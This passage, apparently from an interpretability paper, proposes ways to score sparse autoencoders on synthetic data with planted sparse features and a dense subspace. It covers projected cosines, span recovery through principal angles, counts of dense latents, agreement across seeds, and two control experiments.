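
The dictionary should be compared with the planted features after removing the dense subspace from both. The score for latent j and feature i is

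mᵢⱼ = cos((I − P)fᵢ, (I − P)dⱼ)

As the example in the last section showed, an SAE can shift a feature by any vector in the dense subspace without losing accuracy or sparsity. The ordinary cosine counts this shift as an error in the sparse feature. At an overlap of 0.4, a latent that points exactly along the part of a feature outside the subspace has an ordinary cosine of 0.77 and fails a threshold of 0.8. After projection, its score is 1. Reporting the ordinary cosine is still useful because the gap between the two scores shows how far the SAE has shifted its directions.

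If 99% of a latent's squared length lies in the dense subspace, projecting out that subspace and rescaling the remaining 1% could turn a trace of a planted feature into a good match. Scoring should therefore include only latents with at least half their squared length outside the subspace. Each latent should be paired with at most one feature, and each feature with at most one latent, using the signed cosine so that a latent pointing away from a feature gets no credit.

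Existing scores would penalise an SAE for representing a dense subspace correctly. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's published results at an L0 of 25, matched correlation is 0.757 for BatchTopK and 0.753 for JumpReLU. If 48 of an SAE's 4,096 latents covered a 24-dimensional dense subspace, each would still be paired with a planted feature, at a cosine of about 0.15. This would lower the overall score by about 0.007, which is more than the 0.004 gap between the two designs.

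The F1 of firing needs a similar change. It should be averaged over planted features instead of latents, with a score of zero for any feature that has no match, so that dense latents neither raise nor lower it. Without this score, the dense part could seem harmless because the cosines are good, even when it pushes sparse latents out of the top k.

A supervised classifier shows how much of the loss in recovery is avoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression classifiers to detect each of the 4,096 most frequent features directly from the activations. The classifiers' mean F1 was 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Training the same classifiers on data with a dense part would show whether the sparse features are still detectable. If the classifiers' F1 stays high while the SAE's falls, the SAE is missing features that can still be detected.

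### Recovery of the span

Since the data don't determine the axes of a Gaussian subspace, the fair comparison is between whole subspaces, using principal angles:

1. Take the latents that fire on more than 10% of samples and add up their contributions to each reconstruction.
2. Put the first r principal components of these sums in the columns of U.
3. Compute the singular values of UᵀV, which are the cosines of the r principal angles.

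If all r cosines are 1, the SAE has found the whole subspace, whichever axes it uses. For two random 24-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is 0.031. The smallest cosine needs reporting too, because an SAE that recovers 23 of the 24 dimensions and misses the other entirely still has an average squared cosine of 0.96.

With this score, we don't count the dense part as missed just because the SAE's latents don't resemble the planted axes. Step 1 selects latents by firing rate because selecting them by alignment with V would guarantee small angles. But if the SAE has split the subspace among rarely active latents, the angles will be large even though FVU_in is small.

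### Counting dense latents

Sun and colleagues' 10% threshold identifies dense latents in real SAEs, but the count alone says little about where they come from. With a known V, one can also check whether most of each latent's squared length lies inside the planted subspace. This gives four groups:

| Firing rate | Mostly inside the subspace | Mostly outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | The dense signal, represented by dense latents | An offset, combined sparse features or an artifact of training |
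| 10% or less | The dense signal, split among rarely active latents | Ordinary sparse latents |

No planted feature in the specification above fires on more than 1% of samples, so a latent in the top-right group can't be a correct copy of one. The split guards against calling every dense latent an artifact. It also guards against the opposite mistake when a frequency penalty is used, since a lower count may only mean that latents have moved from the top-left group to the bottom-left.

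### Agreement across seeds

On purely sparse data, agreement between training runs is a good guide to recovery. Across the synthetic settings of Choi and colleagues, agreement between dictionaries from different runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the planted directions, and the correlation for coefficients was 0.99. A dense subspace should weaken this relationship, because its axes can differ between runs.

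Two SAEs can also agree without recovering the planted features, so a high sharing rate doesn't prove that the shared directions are correct. Marks and colleagues found a cluster of latents that closely matched between two SAEs but resembled none of the planted features. The cluster had about 15 latents per SAE in some runs and about five in others, and these latents were active much less often than the rest.

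The sharing rate should be computed separately for latents inside and outside the planted subspace, and principal angles both between seeds and against V. If the rate inside the subspace is low but the angles between seeds are small, only the axes differ. A low rate outside the subspace suggests that the autoencoder is not recovering the sparse features consistently. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate each latent's chance of reappearing from 95 other runs. With five seeds, there are only four other runs, so the estimate for one latent can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and group averages are more useful than figures for individual latents.

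### Two controls

The first control sets c to zero and keeps the same planted features, coefficients, offset and noise. It shows how much the SAE would have missed anyway. It also removes the side effect of changing ρ, because the planted features are equally crowded in both runs.

What the comparison between runs with and without the dense part measures depends on k. If both runs use k = 32, the difference in recovery includes the effect of the dense signal using some of the active latents. If the run with the dense part uses k = 56 and the control uses k = 32, about as many active latents remain for sparse features in both, so any remaining difference must have another cause, such as interference or poor training. Running the control at k = 56 as well would show whether extra active latents reduce recovery by themselves.

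The second control replaces Vc with Gaussian noise of the same total variance, spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. The noise has a standard deviation of √(96/768), or 0.35, in every direction, so an encoder vector aligned with a planted feature receives exactly as much interference as it does from the dense subspace in the main specification, and only the rank differs. Without this control, one could mistake a drop in recovery that any extra variance would cause for an effect of low rank.

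Only the feature scores are comparable here, because a few active latents can't reconstruct noise in 768 dimensions. An encoder vector can avoid the dense subspace by turning perpendicular to it, with little loss, but every direction contains some full-rank noise. Reconstructing the subspace takes up to 24 active latents per sample, but k = 56 leaves enough for the sparse features, so the SAE should recover them at least as well with the dense subspace as with the noise. If it does worse, it has probably failed to learn the subspace cleanly, since neither interference nor a shortage of active latents explains the loss.
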